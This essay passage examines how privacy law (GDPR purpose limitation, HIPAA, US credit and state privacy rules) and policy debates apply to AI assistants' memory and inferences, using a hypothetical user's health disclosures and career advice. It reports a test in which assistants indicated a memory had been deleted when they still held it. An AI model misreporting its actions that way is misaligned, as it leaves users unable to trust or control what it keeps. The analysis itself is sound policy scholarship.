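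The guidelines are not binding, but Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) made much the same rule enforceable. Companies must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party interpreted nearly identical wording in the earlier directive to mean that anything a company does with data after collecting it, including storing it, is further processing. Drawing a conclusion from Dana's remarks would therefore count, as would letting it affect an answer, whether or not anyone else sees the result.

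The regulators also noted that the rule forbids new uses that are incompatible with the old purpose, rather than requiring new uses to be compatible, which leaves companies some room. But they rejected a purely formal test, which would compare the new use with the company's written statement of purposes. Companies could pass such a test by having lawyers draft broad statements. The regulators favoured looking at how people in the situation would understand the purpose.

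Recent discussion of AI assistants often omits this part of the tradition. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an article on the OECD's own AI policy site, calls for encryption, limits on how long companies keep chats, clearer rules on who can read them, and provisions for what happens to them after a user dies. These proposals all concern access to conversations rather than how a conversation about health might affect next month's career advice.

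### Dana's job offer under the compatibility test

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. They closely follow the four that the Working Party recommended, and the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) now sets out the test separately in Article 8A. Suppose Dana told the assistant about her sleepless nights to get breathing exercises, and it now lets the disorder it inferred count against the job.

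The first factor is the link between the two purposes. In *Digi* (2022), which concerned an internet provider that copied customer data into a test database, the EU Court of Justice explained that the factors reflect the need for a concrete and sufficiently close link. Dana's remarks relate to work because she sleeps badly before meetings. Suggesting an exercise on the morning of a presentation would be a natural next use of those remarks, but judging which jobs suit her is much further from what she asked for.

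The next factor is the context in which the company collected the data, including its relationship with the person. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party asked what a reasonable person in that situation would expect, and thought that a more surprising use was more likely to be incompatible. It suggested that people expect stricter confidentiality and tighter limits on further use from some services, such as diaries and note-taking apps. An assistant that a user tells about her nights resembles these services. The company's case is still strongest on this factor, because it advertises memory as a way to carry information from one conversation to the next. But a user who expects the assistant to remember her diet may not expect it to assess her mental health and apply the result to her career.

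The nature of the data counts clearly against the company, because Dana's case involves health and the information is a guess. The GDPR protects health data more strictly, and the regulators thought that more sensitive information had fewer compatible uses.

The fourth factor is how the new use might affect her. She could lose a better-paid job or avoid one that would make her miserable. The Working Party counted good and bad effects, including distress, and treated uncertainty as a reason for caution. It also considered whether the company could reach its goal in a less harmful way. Here the company could, because the assistant can mention the public speaking and ask how she feels about it.

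The final factor is safeguards. Article 6(4) gives encryption and pseudonymization as examples, which protect Dana from outsiders but do not affect advice that only she sees. A clear notice, a chance to refuse, or what the Working Party called functional separation would be more useful. Functional separation means using technical measures to keep data held for one function from supporting decisions about the person. An assistant would have this kind of safeguard if it made health memories unavailable when answering career questions.

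Silently counting Dana's anxiety disorder against the job would probably fail the compatibility test, because the only significant factor in its favour is that the assistant's memory is advertised. Her consent could change the outcome, since the test doesn't apply to a new purpose based on consent. If she asks the assistant to weigh her anxiety, it may do so.

Purpose limitation alone does not cover the vaccine question. Dana's worries and the vaccine are both health matters, so a company could plausibly claim that it used the information for its original purpose when the assistant withheld the rate. The GDPR also requires companies to process data fairly, which might cover the case. But purpose limitation restricts only why a company may use a trait, whereas a use limit, as defined earlier, restricts which features of the answer the trait may change.

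### American rules on health and credit

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but some of its industry-specific laws separate use from disclosure more sharply than the European texts do. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) defines disclosure as releasing health information outside the organization that holds it, and use as sharing, applying, examining or analysing it inside that organization. Hospitals and insurers may use or disclose this information only in ways the rule permits.

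The distinction between using information and revealing it matters in practice. Many American employers sponsor their workers' health insurance, so they can lawfully hold medical information about their staff. Before an employer receives identifiable records from the plan to help run it, it must generally agree not to use them for employment decisions. A manager who saw a claim for anxiety treatment while administering the plan, and then passed the employee over for promotion because of it, would break that agreement without telling anyone. The company doctor in the earlier discussion of information flows raises the same problem, which American law resolves for health plans with a rule on use.

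HIPAA would rarely protect Dana herself. It applies to health plans, most health care providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and companies that handle data for any of them. A general-purpose assistant that she uses at home normally isn't any of these, even when she tells it more than she tells her doctor.

Credit law offers a closer model for a use limit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, as amended, forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, religion, sex, marital status and, with some exceptions, age. Lenders often know these things anyway, and federal rules even require mortgage lenders to ask applicants about their race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can look for discrimination. The regulation that implements the act lets a lender consider any information it obtains, as long as it doesn't use the information to discriminate on a prohibited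 ground. Under the same regulation, a lender assessing an applicant may not infer that people of her sex or age are likely to have children and lose income as a result.

Under a 2003 amendment to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lenders generally may not obtain or use medical information to decide who gets credit. A lender that receives such information without asking for it doesn't break the rule merely by having it. Lenders may also treat a medical debt like any other debt. A loan officer can consider that an applicant owes a hospital $8,000, but not the illness that led to the bill. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule in January 2025 to end this allowance for medical debts, but a federal court in Texas struck the rule down that July.

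These laws name a trait and an outcome that it may not affect. They have the same structure as the formal definition given earlier, with the lending decision as *g* and the applicant's race as *t*. A rule with this structure would cover the vaccine question, which purpose limitation handles poorly, because it would forbid the assistant to change the rate it gives based on the user's anxiety, whatever the purpose. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also addresses invisibility by entitling rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal.

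Credit law shows that a legislature can regulate how much weight a lender gives a fact it knows, but writing such a rule for open-ended conversation is a much larger task. A loan decision is a single recorded event with a few possible results, while an assistant gives thousands of kinds of answers. The assistant also works for the person it is advising, whereas a lender and an applicant have opposed interests. Legislators chose the protected grounds for credit after decades of documented discrimination, and nobody has a comparable record for AI advice.

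### How the law treats inferences

European law protects more than what Dana said. In *Nowak* (2017), which concerned an examiner's comments on a candidate's script, the EU Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments of a person can be personal data. It took longer to settle whether an inference also belongs to the special categories of data, such as health or political opinion.

The leading case, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), arose from a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from that name, even though a name isn't sensitive in itself. So the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether the special categories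 include information that someone can only deduce.

The GDPR's wording supported both a broad and a narrow reading. It refers to data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs, which fits deduction, but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which suggests a more direct connection. The Court of Justice of the European Union declined to divide the categories. It pointed out that the GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" a person's state of health, and that a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of giving sensitive matters extra protection. It concluded that data which could indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation belong to the special categories. In its summary of the case, the court stated more generally that the stronger protection doesn't exclude data that are liable to reveal sensitive information indirectly.

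Later cases make it difficult to argue that the ruling protects people only against disclosure, even though it concerned data published on the internet. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* groups it with two other judgments, neither of which depended on publication. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), which concerned Facebook's tracking of its users on other websites and apps, the court held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that a customer's online order for medicines sold only in pharmacies is health data, even if it is only probable that the customer intends to take them. These rulings would make it hard to exclude Dana's supposed disorder from sensitive data, even though the assistant may have guessed wrong.

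The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2026), given on 14 July, concerned the online publication of an athlete's ban for breaking anti-doping rules and the reasons for the ban. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the court found that whether such information counts as health data depends on context, so the same detail can be neutral in one setting and sensitive in another. On that reasoning, "I slept badly" might be ordinary data while Dana is shopping for a mattress and health data once a system treats it as evidence of a disorder.

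If the inferred disorder is health data, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the company from processing it unless an exception applies. For a consumer assistant, the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent. European law therefore in effect starts by limiting the inference of sensitive traits, and the question of how they may be used arises only after consent. Purpose limitation matters more as a separate safeguard for traits outside Article 9's special categories, such as wealth, expertise or a tendency to give in under pressure.

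The California Consumer Privacy Act, by contrast, covers inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's characteristics. Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer writing for the IAPP (an association of privacy professionals), notes that businesses must disclose these inferences to the consumer even when they come from public information. Loomba and Leong add that the act gives people a right to correct inaccurate information, so Dana could dispute the inference that she has the disorder if she found out about it.

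Californians also have a right to limit both the use and the disclosure of their sensitive personal information. Voters approved it in 2020, and it took effect in 2023. But it applies only after a consumer invokes it, and even then the business may keep using the information as needed to provide the service an average consumer would reasonably expect, and for certain other purposes such as security. A company could argue that people who use an assistant with memory expect it to draw on everything they have told it.

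The right also doesn't cover sensitive information that a business collects or processes "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer". This exemption probably applies when Dana asks for a breathing exercise and the assistant provides one. It probably doesn't apply when a background process reads her old chats to compile a summary of her, because the purpose is to describe her. Fresh inference falls in between, since a model may detect her anxiety from her phrasing and adjust its advice even though nobody designed it to infer anything about her. The lack of such a purpose could put the information outside the right in California, but it would make no difference in the EU under *Meta Platforms*.

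Colorado has the most specific rules. Regulations under the Colorado Privacy Act define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions that a company draws from personal data and uses to indicate things like someone's religion, health or sexual orientation. Dickey gives the example of a company that deduces a person's religion from location data showing a visit to a mosque. The company normally needs consent. For adults, it doesn't need consent if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer, it deletes the data and the inference within 24 hours, it shares neither with anyone, and it uses them only for the purpose it disclosed.

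These conditions combine all three kinds of limit. They restrict disclosure by banning sharing, use by banning other purposes, and memory by setting a deadline for deletion. An assistant that noticed Dana's distress during one conversation, answered more gently and kept nothing might meet them. An assistant that kept a record of her disorder until she received a job offer would need her consent. But the list of protected matters doesn't include political opinions, so the rules wouldn't stop an assistant from tailoring its answers to a guess about how someone votes.

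### When the purpose is personalization

The main objection to relying on purpose limitation is that companies choose their own purposes. If a company states in its privacy notice that it collects conversations "to personalize answers", then steering Dana away from the job counts as personalization, and so does withholding the side-effect rate. No use would be incompatible with that purpose, so the principle would permit the uses it was supposed to restrict.

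The requirement that purposes be specific exists to prevent this. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party held that a purpose must be detailed enough to show which processing it does and doesn't include. It gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that would usually be too vague, and "personalizing answers" is hardly more precise. A company may group related operations under one overall purpose, but it shouldn't use a single broad purpose to justify uses that are only remotely connected to the original one. If a notice is misleading or inconsistent, regulators should work out the real purpose from the facts and from what users reasonably expected.

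The *Meta Platforms* judgment offers some support, although it concerned the legal basis for processing data rather than how precisely a company must define its purposes. Meta argued that it needed to process users' data to perform its contract with them, because the contract promised personalized content. The court accepted that personalization was useful to users but doubted that it was necessary for a social network, since the company could offer an equivalent service without it. The judgment shows that personalization can be challenged even when a contract promises it.

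A company might commit to using an assistant's memories only for a specific purpose, such as "to suggest exercises and adjust the tone of conversations about your health". It could not then use them to rank job offers. The more precisely it described its purposes, the closer they would come to limiting which features of an answer the memories could affect.

This reply has weaknesses. The Working Party's opinion was guidance on an older law, and it said only that vague purposes "usually" fail and that the detail required depends on context. The standard of reasonable expectations can also shift, and the regulators thought a new use might become acceptable as society's expectations changed. If every major assistant lets health memories influence career advice, users may come to expect it, and that expectation would help justify the practice. The moral case for a use limit doesn't have this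 problem, because a vaccine's side-effect rate is the same whatever people expect from their assistants.

### A law under revision and questions still open

The European rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position keeps the present definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Final negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, which it had not done when White wrote on 22 October. In *Ranking*, the Austrian privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament to the package's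 parts on the GDPR and electronic privacy.

Two of the changes affect use limits. A presidency draft at the Council of the EU would treat scientific research as compatible with the original purpose without a further test. That could make it easier for a company to study old conversations, but it wouldn't allow the assistant to apply them to Dana's job offer.

The other, more important change is a new exception the Commission proposed, which would let companies process special categories of data, under conditions, when they develop or operate an AI system. Latvia objected, in comments submitted to the Council of the EU, that an exception for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. The word "operate" could cover an assistant answering its users. But the Commission wrote the exception mainly for sensitive data that end up in a system unintentionally, and included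 a safeguard that limits use as well as disclosure. If removing such data would take disproportionate effort, the company would have to keep them from influencing outputs and from reaching third parties. White reports that the member states' version adds safeguards on sensitive data in AI training, and the final wording will depend on the negotiations.

None of the European rulings described here involved an assistant advising its own user. They leave open whether health advice and career advice from the same assistant are separate purposes or both fall under a single purpose of "general assistance." They also don't settle whether users who turn on memory are explicitly consenting to inferences about their health, which they may not realize the system will draw.

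It is equally uncertain whether advice can count as a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and Dana makes her own decision about the job. But in *SCHUFA* (2023) the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision when a lender draws strongly on it, and Dana may rely just as heavily on her assistant's recommendation. Unlike a borrower, who can't overrule the lender, Dana can ignore the advice. A court would have to decide how much that freedom matters when she doesn't know what shaped the recommendation.

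## Two alternatives: limiting what is inferred and stored, or leaving the choice to users

Some critics of AI memory would keep European law's ban on inferring sensitive traits but put little trust in its exception for users who consent. If the assistant never infers or stores that Dana has an anxiety disorder, nobody has to decide later how it may use that information. Others would leave the choice to users, letting assistants remember and infer freely as long as people can find out what the assistant knows about them and change it.

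### Whether to regulate collection or use

The first position grew out of an older dispute over privacy law. In the early 2010s, companies were gathering much more data than before, and privacy experts disagreed over whether the law should keep restricting what companies collected or focus on what they did with it. According to IAPP's *The Future of Data Collection and Use*, some advocates and regulators derided calls to update the OECD's privacy principles. Fred Cate, a privacy scholar at Indiana University, argued that the traditional principles, and the way regulators applied them, were no longer enough.

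The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers, agreed with Cate. The first recommendation in its report *Big Data and Privacy* (2014) was that policy should focus more on the actual uses of data and less on its collection and analysis. PCAST defined a use as an event in which a program acts on data, or on conclusions drawn from data, in a way that can harm someone.

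Its main reason was that nobody can tell at the time of collection what data will later reveal. A sensitive fact may emerge only when someone combines two harmless sources or applies a method that doesn't exist yet. Dana's requests for breathing exercises, for example, suggest a disorder only when a system reads them together. PCAST also thought that most data have both good and bad uses. Health and genetic records can lead to better treatment, or to someone losing a job or insurance. And because companies keep copies in many places, PCAST saw no reliable way to confirm deletion and advised policymakers to assume that data, once created, are permanent.

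PCAST was especially doubtful about regulating inference. Because analysis happens out of sight and doesn't affect the person until somebody acts on the result, PCAST thought it might not be feasible to regulate conclusions that nobody had published or used. It was also sceptical about limiting collection, with a narrow exception for plainly private settings such as health measurements. That exception depended on people being able to give meaningful consent, which PCAST didn't think they could do yet.

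Consent was the other weak point of the traditional approach. In *Science*, Landau (2015) argued that telling people about data collection makes little sense when data is collected in countless small events, and that the number and complexity of the decisions make consent unrealistic. She cited a 2008 estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies they encounter.

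In 2015 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, considered use limits for internet-connected devices and declined to rely on them alone. According to a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, the staff objected that no law or widely adopted code listed the acceptable uses, so it was unclear who would decide which uses were harmful. Use limits also did not address the risks of gathering and keeping huge amounts of data, such as theft, or people's objections to the collection itself. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Statement on FTC Internet of Things Report* called the staff's position overly cautious, since some beneficial uses need more data than a strict minimum or fall outside the original context.

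Helen Nissenbaum's *Deregulating Collection* (2017) gave the name "big data exceptionalism" to the view that data science is too valuable to be held back by limits on collection. She thought this view rested on confused terms and exaggerated claims, and she was suspicious of how well it suited the dominant companies. Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, and Craig Mundie, a senior adviser at Microsoft, both sat on the PCAST working group. Their membership is a reason to check whether limiting collection was as impractical as the group believed, though it doesn't make the group's reasons wrong.

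Nissenbaum thought the difficulty of limiting data collection was no reason to give up on it. In a lecture at Brown University, reported in The Brown Daily Herald's *NYU professor questions big data collection* (2016), she pointed out that governments don't give up on stopping financial fraud just because it is difficult. She also gave an example of collection that seems wrong in itself. In 2010 it emerged that Google's Street View cars had also been collecting data from unencrypted Wi-Fi networks. If only use matters, Google did nothing objectionable until it used the data.

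Nissenbaum's deeper objection was about power. Schneier (2016), in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, explains that she relied on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who held that one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's affairs, even if they never do. A company that holds a record of Dana's disorder has this power over her. It may leave the record alone for years and start using it after a change of owner or business model.

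The objection is strongest where rules on use are weak. In the lecture, Nissenbaum described freedom as not being subject to others' power to act toward us "in an arbitrary way". If a company faces inspections, and fines if Dana's health affects her career advice, it still has the record but can't use it however it likes. If nobody can check whether the company keeps a promise not to use the record, it has almost as much power over her as it would without the promise, and deleting the record is the only real protection.

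The 2014 dispute is only partly comparable to the present one. Regulating use was the lenient option then because it was meant to replace limits on collection, but it is stricter than limiting disclosure. Limiting use also doesn't require letting companies collect whatever they want. The OECD guidelines have contained both a collection principle and a use principle since 1980.

### Collecting less until safeguards exist

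In their January 2026 *MIT Technology Review* article, *What AI "remembers" about you is privacy's next frontier*, Miranda Bogen and Ruchika Joshi argue for limiting collection until adequate safeguards exist. Bogen runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit where Joshi is a fellow. Both had already written about the problems that lead to this conclusion.

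In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Bogen observes that people may use one assistant to write work emails, interpret blood tests and plan a budget. She asks what would stop it from drawing on all of that when they ask which careers might suit them. This is almost exactly Dana's situation. Bogen, who used to work on AI policy at Meta, doesn't expect companies to hold back voluntarily. Language models are fairly interchangeable, so a company gains a lot from an assistant personalized enough to keep users from leaving. Computing power is also expensive, which pushes companies to earn money from what they know about users, for example by promoting sponsored products.

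*We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* (Joshi, 2025) found no reliable way to keep a medical disclosure in one conversation out of a work email in another. At best, users could switch memory off completely. Joshi wanted to give instructions such as "Only remember health conversations when I explicitly ask for health advice". Claude's separate project memories now partly meet this need, but Dana would have to foresee which project a remark belonged in, and she may mention her sleepless nights while preparing a presentation.

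Joshi's remedy in 2025 was to give users more control over memory, so the call for less collection is best read as a temporary rule. It would lapse once a developer could demonstrate that memories about a user's health don't affect career advice. That makes it easier to accept than Nissenbaum's objection, which would apply to any company with unchecked power over its users' data. But it is hard to decide when a developer has met that condition. Developers have a motive to declare their safeguards adequate early, and an outsider who wanted to contradict them would need a way to measure whether a memory had affected an answer.

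Waiting would also deprive Dana of the help that her history can give in a crisis. A user who has never confided anything sensitive would lose little, but someone with a long illness who consults the assistant every week could lose most of what makes the product useful.

### When the model infers the trait again

A limit on stored inferences is more practical now than PCAST expected in 2014. An assistant often stores a conclusion about Dana as a readable sentence, which the system can check before saving. PCAST suggested that regulation might work at the "moment of particularization", when analysis produces information about a particular person. Writing "has an anxiety disorder" into Dana's file is one such moment.

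But deleting that sentence may not be enough. Bogen notes that saved memories are separate from the transcripts of the conversations they came from, so users may have to delete both. If Dana deletes only the memory, the system could later retrieve an old chat in which she describes lying awake before a meeting, and the model could draw the same conclusion again. To prevent this, an inference limit would have to exclude her own words, as FENCE does when it keeps whole conversations out of memory. That excludes much more than guesses about her, so it causes larger losses, which later experiments measure.

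An empty memory doesn't stop an assistant from making new inferences either. Suppose Dana asks about the job offer and adds that she has hardly slept since it arrived and barely got through her last presentation. A model can guess a diagnosis she hasn't stated. Could she avoid this by choosing her words more carefully?

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested how well people can anticipate and prevent a language model's inferences about a writer. They showed 240 Americans short texts written in the style of online comments. A language model could infer one personal attribute from each text, such as the writer's age, income or relationship status. Each participant read four texts and estimated how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes. They did only a little better than chance. The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the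 text to prevent the inference while keeping the meaning. When the researchers ran the inference again, only 28% of the rewrites prevented it. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. Making the text vaguer or more abstract worked better.

ChatGPT did better than the participants at the same task, so software could offer some help, although Wang and colleagues found that Rescriber, a tool designed to remove personal information, did worse than people. The 28% may not apply to someone like Dana, because the texts were synthetic and health was not among the attributes. But unlike Dana, the participants knew which attribute to hide. She also might not want to hide anything, because a vaguer message would get her less useful advice.

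One alternative is to stop the model from inferring anything sensitive. Inference can be objectionable even if nothing follows from it, as an article in Tech Policy Press explains. People who post on Reddit accept that other users will read their opinions, but they don't generally expect to reveal sensitive demographic details to anyone who can analyse the posts. Unlike a stranger analysing Reddit, however, an assistant has to make inferences to understand its user at all. If Dana writes that her chest is tight again, the assistant can't respond sensibly without considering what may be wrong with her. A ban on every sensitive inference would make it useless when she most needs it.

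After the model has picked up the cue, a developer can still prevent the system from saving the inference, keep the model from naming a disorder, and try to stop the cue from changing the recommendation about the job. The last of these is a use limit, so protecting Dana from new inferences requires use limits as well, however little the assistant stores.

Limiting storage still protects users in ways that a use limit can't. If the company keeps no record of an inferred trait, thieves can't steal it, a court can't order the company to hand it over, and a new owner can't find a new purpose for it. Limiting storage also reduces the trait's influence on later answers. A question about whether to accept a job contains far less evidence of anxiety than several months of conversations, so an assistant that kept nothing would often have little basis for inferring it.

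### ITIF's case for open personalization

Defenders of personalization start from how much people like it. *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* sets out their view in detail. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, published the report in May 2026, and its president, Daniel Castro, wrote it. He traces personalization back through customized ringtones, film recommendations and the browser cookie, which a Netscape engineer developed in 1994 so that an online shop could keep track of what was in a customer's basket. Users get annoyed when software loses their settings or makes them enter the same information twice, and Castro argues that AI memory meets the same demand.

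His main argument is about autonomy, which is also part of the case for use limits. Critics tend to think of autonomy as freedom from influence, but Castro points out that people also need to be able to act effectively when they have more options than they can examine. He cites Herbert Simon's observation that a wealth of information creates a scarcity of attention. An assistant that knows someone works nights and can't eat gluten can reduce two hundred restaurants to four. The user can still ignore the suggestions, as a driver can ignore a navigation app's route.

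ITIF also argues from experience with earlier technologies. In the 2000s activists called the radio tags that shops attached to goods "spy chips" and warned of mass surveillance. The tags ended up mostly in warehouses, toll booths and hotel key cards. Shoppers joined loyalty schemes despite warnings about profiling, because they wanted the discounts. Castro calls this pattern the "privacy panic cycle". He adds that strict rules have drawbacks, citing research that found less venture capital investment in European technology start-ups after the GDPR and examples of companies delaying AI features in Europe.

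He concludes that governments should "regulate harmful outcomes, not memory, learning, or personalization itself". Users should be able to find out when a service personalizes its answers and what it keeps or infers about them, and to edit or delete what it remembers. They should also be able to take their profiles to a competitor.

This position is partly compatible with use limits. ITIF opposes treating inference as a problem in itself, but it asks whether a system uses inferred information to discriminate unfairly, deceive or coerce, and it counts obscuring material information among the harms that deserve attention. An assistant that leaves the side-effect rate out of Dana's vaccine answer obscures material information. The disagreement is mainly about timing, since ITIF wants scrutiny to follow demonstrable harm, while a use limit forbids certain effects in advance. Dana can't demonstrate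 a harm she doesn't know about, so ITIF's approach would protect her only if somebody else tested assistants for such effects.

The comparison with a navigation app has the same weakness. A driver can see the other roads on the map and soon finds out if the recommended one is slow. Dana sees one piece of advice about the job and can't see what the assistant would have told her without the stored trait, so although she can reject the advice, she has no particular reason to.

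The historical argument is some evidence against predictions of disaster, but weaker evidence that people accept silent influence, because customers could see their discounts and decide whether the card was worth having. The popularity of memory shows that users like the effects they notice. Castro also acknowledges that regulatory pressure helped shape how markets developed, so the fact that earlier fears didn't come true doesn't show that rules were unnecessary.

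### Which inferences people accept

Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that read a person's exported ChatGPT history, extracted facts from it and inferred further things about the person, linking each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States explored the results. Each picked one inference from each of six categories, such as relationships, interests or psychological traits, and the tool added the most sensitive of the remaining inferences in each category. This gave the participants 215 inferences to rate, as one was missing.

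Their average comfort was 4.0 on a five-point scale, and they reported much more interest than distress. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising bothered them most. The 23 inferences of this kind had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but unsurprising. One woman who read that she might be socially isolated did not dispute it but was startled that the system could tell.

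Participants judged 166 of the inferences accurate, but thought that 23 of these were not useful for the system to know. Often these inferences concerned a part of their lives unrelated to their use of the system. One participant, for example, used ChatGPT for work and saw no reason for it to remember family matters. Another 22 inferences were inaccurate and also made participants uncomfortable. In one case, a participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the system mistook a detail in it for a fact about the participant.

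Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. The table shows the averages for all inferences and for the two categories that differed most.

| Proposed use | All inferences | Relationships | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform improves future conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers choose which ads to show | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside tools personalize actions they take for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

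People minded much less when the information stayed with the platform, but this doesn't show that limiting only disclosure is enough. The question about the platform described the use as improving conversations, which few people would object to. Nobody asked the participants whether ChatGPT could use a fear they had never mentioned to decide which job to recommend. Each question also combined a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to advertisers having the information or to its use in advertising.

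The interviews in the study by Monteiro and colleagues addressed the issue more directly. One participant found visible recommendations less intrusive than a system that changes how it talks to you, because "that's when it gets creepy". Another drew a diagram with three zones. Nobody should have access to the participant's personal life, the platform could see day-to-day tasks but not use them for personalization, and it could personalize based on professional interests. The middle zone is a limit on use, which the participant included without being asked for one.

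These are the views of 18 mostly young people who knew a lot about AI. The inferences came from the researchers' tool and may differ from those ChatGPT makes. Seeing each inference laid out with its evidence may also have made the participants less concerned, as looking at a privacy dashboard did in earlier research cited in the paper. In ordinary use, most inferences never appear on a dashboard.

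### What users can see and how much they can decide

Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* describes "memory sources", a ChatGPT feature that shows users some of the context used to personalize an answer. OpenAI released it in May 2026 with a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, which draws more heavily on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user has connected it, Gmail. Users can correct or delete an outdated memory, or switch to a temporary chat that neither uses nor updates memory.

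This could help Dana. If she saw an old conversation about breathing exercises listed under the advice on her job offer, she would have reason to ask why the assistant had used it. But even a complete list of sources wouldn't show how each one affected the advice. The old conversation might have changed the recommendation, or only made the wording kinder. And if the model inferred a trait from how she phrased her question, there would be no stored source to list. She could ask the assistant to explain itself, but its explanation might not be reliable.

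Seeing a memory is of limited use if the controls don't work as people expect. When Bogen and her colleagues tested several assistants, deletion sometimes worked, but at other times the assistant indicated that it had removed a memory and further questioning revealed that it still had it. A reader who tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT couldn't, and the products have changed since, so the result is weak evidence of how deletion works today. Joshi repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask her one question at a time. It saved several versions of the instruction but didn't reliably follow it. Dana could likewise write her own use limit, telling the assistant never to let her health affect career advice, and see the rule saved in her settings without knowing whether it had any effect.

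Leaving the choice to users could also require more decisions than they can manage. Monteiro and colleagues concluded that a single opt-out doesn't fit what their participants wanted. In their view, users should be able to see the evidence for each new inference before accepting or rejecting it, and later correct it, restrict it or let it expire. Users should also approve each recipient and purpose. But the researchers recognized that asking for permission every time an outside tool acts could become too great a burden.

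Users in the ChatGPT data-donation study who had memory entries averaged about 32 each. If Dana had that many and decided separately whether each could affect facts, recommendations, tone and emergency advice, she would face 128 choices. Participants in the inference study had half an hour to answer questions about 12 inferences, or two and a half minutes for each. At that speed, 32 entries would take her about 80 minutes, and the assistant would keep adding more. A settings page would be quicker than a research questionnaire, but few people would keep reviewing their entries. ITIF similarly warns that constant permission requests reduce people's practical autonomy.

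A single switch makes Dana choose between an assistant that remembers everything and one that remembers nothing, while detailed settings take more attention than most people will give them. To avoid this problem with apps, PCAST proposed in 2014 that trusted organizations publish standard privacy profiles. A user might choose one from the American Civil Liberties Union that emphasized individual rights, or one from Consumer Reports that gave more weight to value for money. Each company would be responsible for following the profile its customer had chosen.

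The idea would suit assistants well. With one decision instead of 128, Dana could choose a profile that lets health memories affect tone and health advice but never career or financial recommendations. But the profile is itself a set of use limits. Letting users choose it may better match what different people want, but someone would still have to define what counts as a health memory or a career recommendation and check whether the assistant complied.

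### Age prediction

Inferred age creates difficulties for every simple rule. In January 2026 OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT, which estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI says the signals include how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use the service and the age they have given. ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence and sexual role play for users it classifies as probably under 18. Adults misclassified as minors can restore full access by verifying their age, for example with a selfie.

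A disclosure limit would hardly affect age prediction, since the system need not tell anyone the user's age. An inference limit that covered age would prohibit it. Open personalization with user controls would permit it, but a child who could switch it off would lose the protection, so even people who generally favour user choice have to make an exception. A use limit could permit it and specify what a predicted age may change. For example, it could allow the assistant to refuse sexual role play with a suspected 15-year-old but require it to give that user the same vaccine side-effect rate it gives everyone else.

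Mistakes are unavoidable, and because most users are adults, even a fairly accurate system would misjudge many of them. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the system flags 90% of them and 5% of the adults. It would flag 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people it restricted would be adults. These rates are invented, but any system that is cautious about missing children will wrongly restrict some adults. The burden on a misjudged adult is modest if they lose only violent fiction. It would be harder to justify if the same guess also made the assistant less frank about medicine or money. To correct the mistake, the adult also has to give the company, or a firm working for it, a picture of their face or other proof of age, which is more personal information than they had provided before.

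## Does keeping a trait unspoken keep it out of the answer?

If an assistant could hold a user's trait in memory without mentioning it or letting it affect its answers, a limit on disclosure would achieve most of what a limit on use would. Researchers can test whether assistants behave this way by comparing what a model writes with and without the trait in memory.

Irrelevant details tend to influence what language models write. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, named this tendency semantic leakage and measured it in 13 models. Telling a model not to mention a detail doesn't reliably prevent it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, though one model with the secret "violin" described a slender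 stringed instrument. When a second copy of the model saw two stories and had to pick the one written with a given word, it chose correctly 64–79% of the time for five of the models, compared with 50% for guessing.

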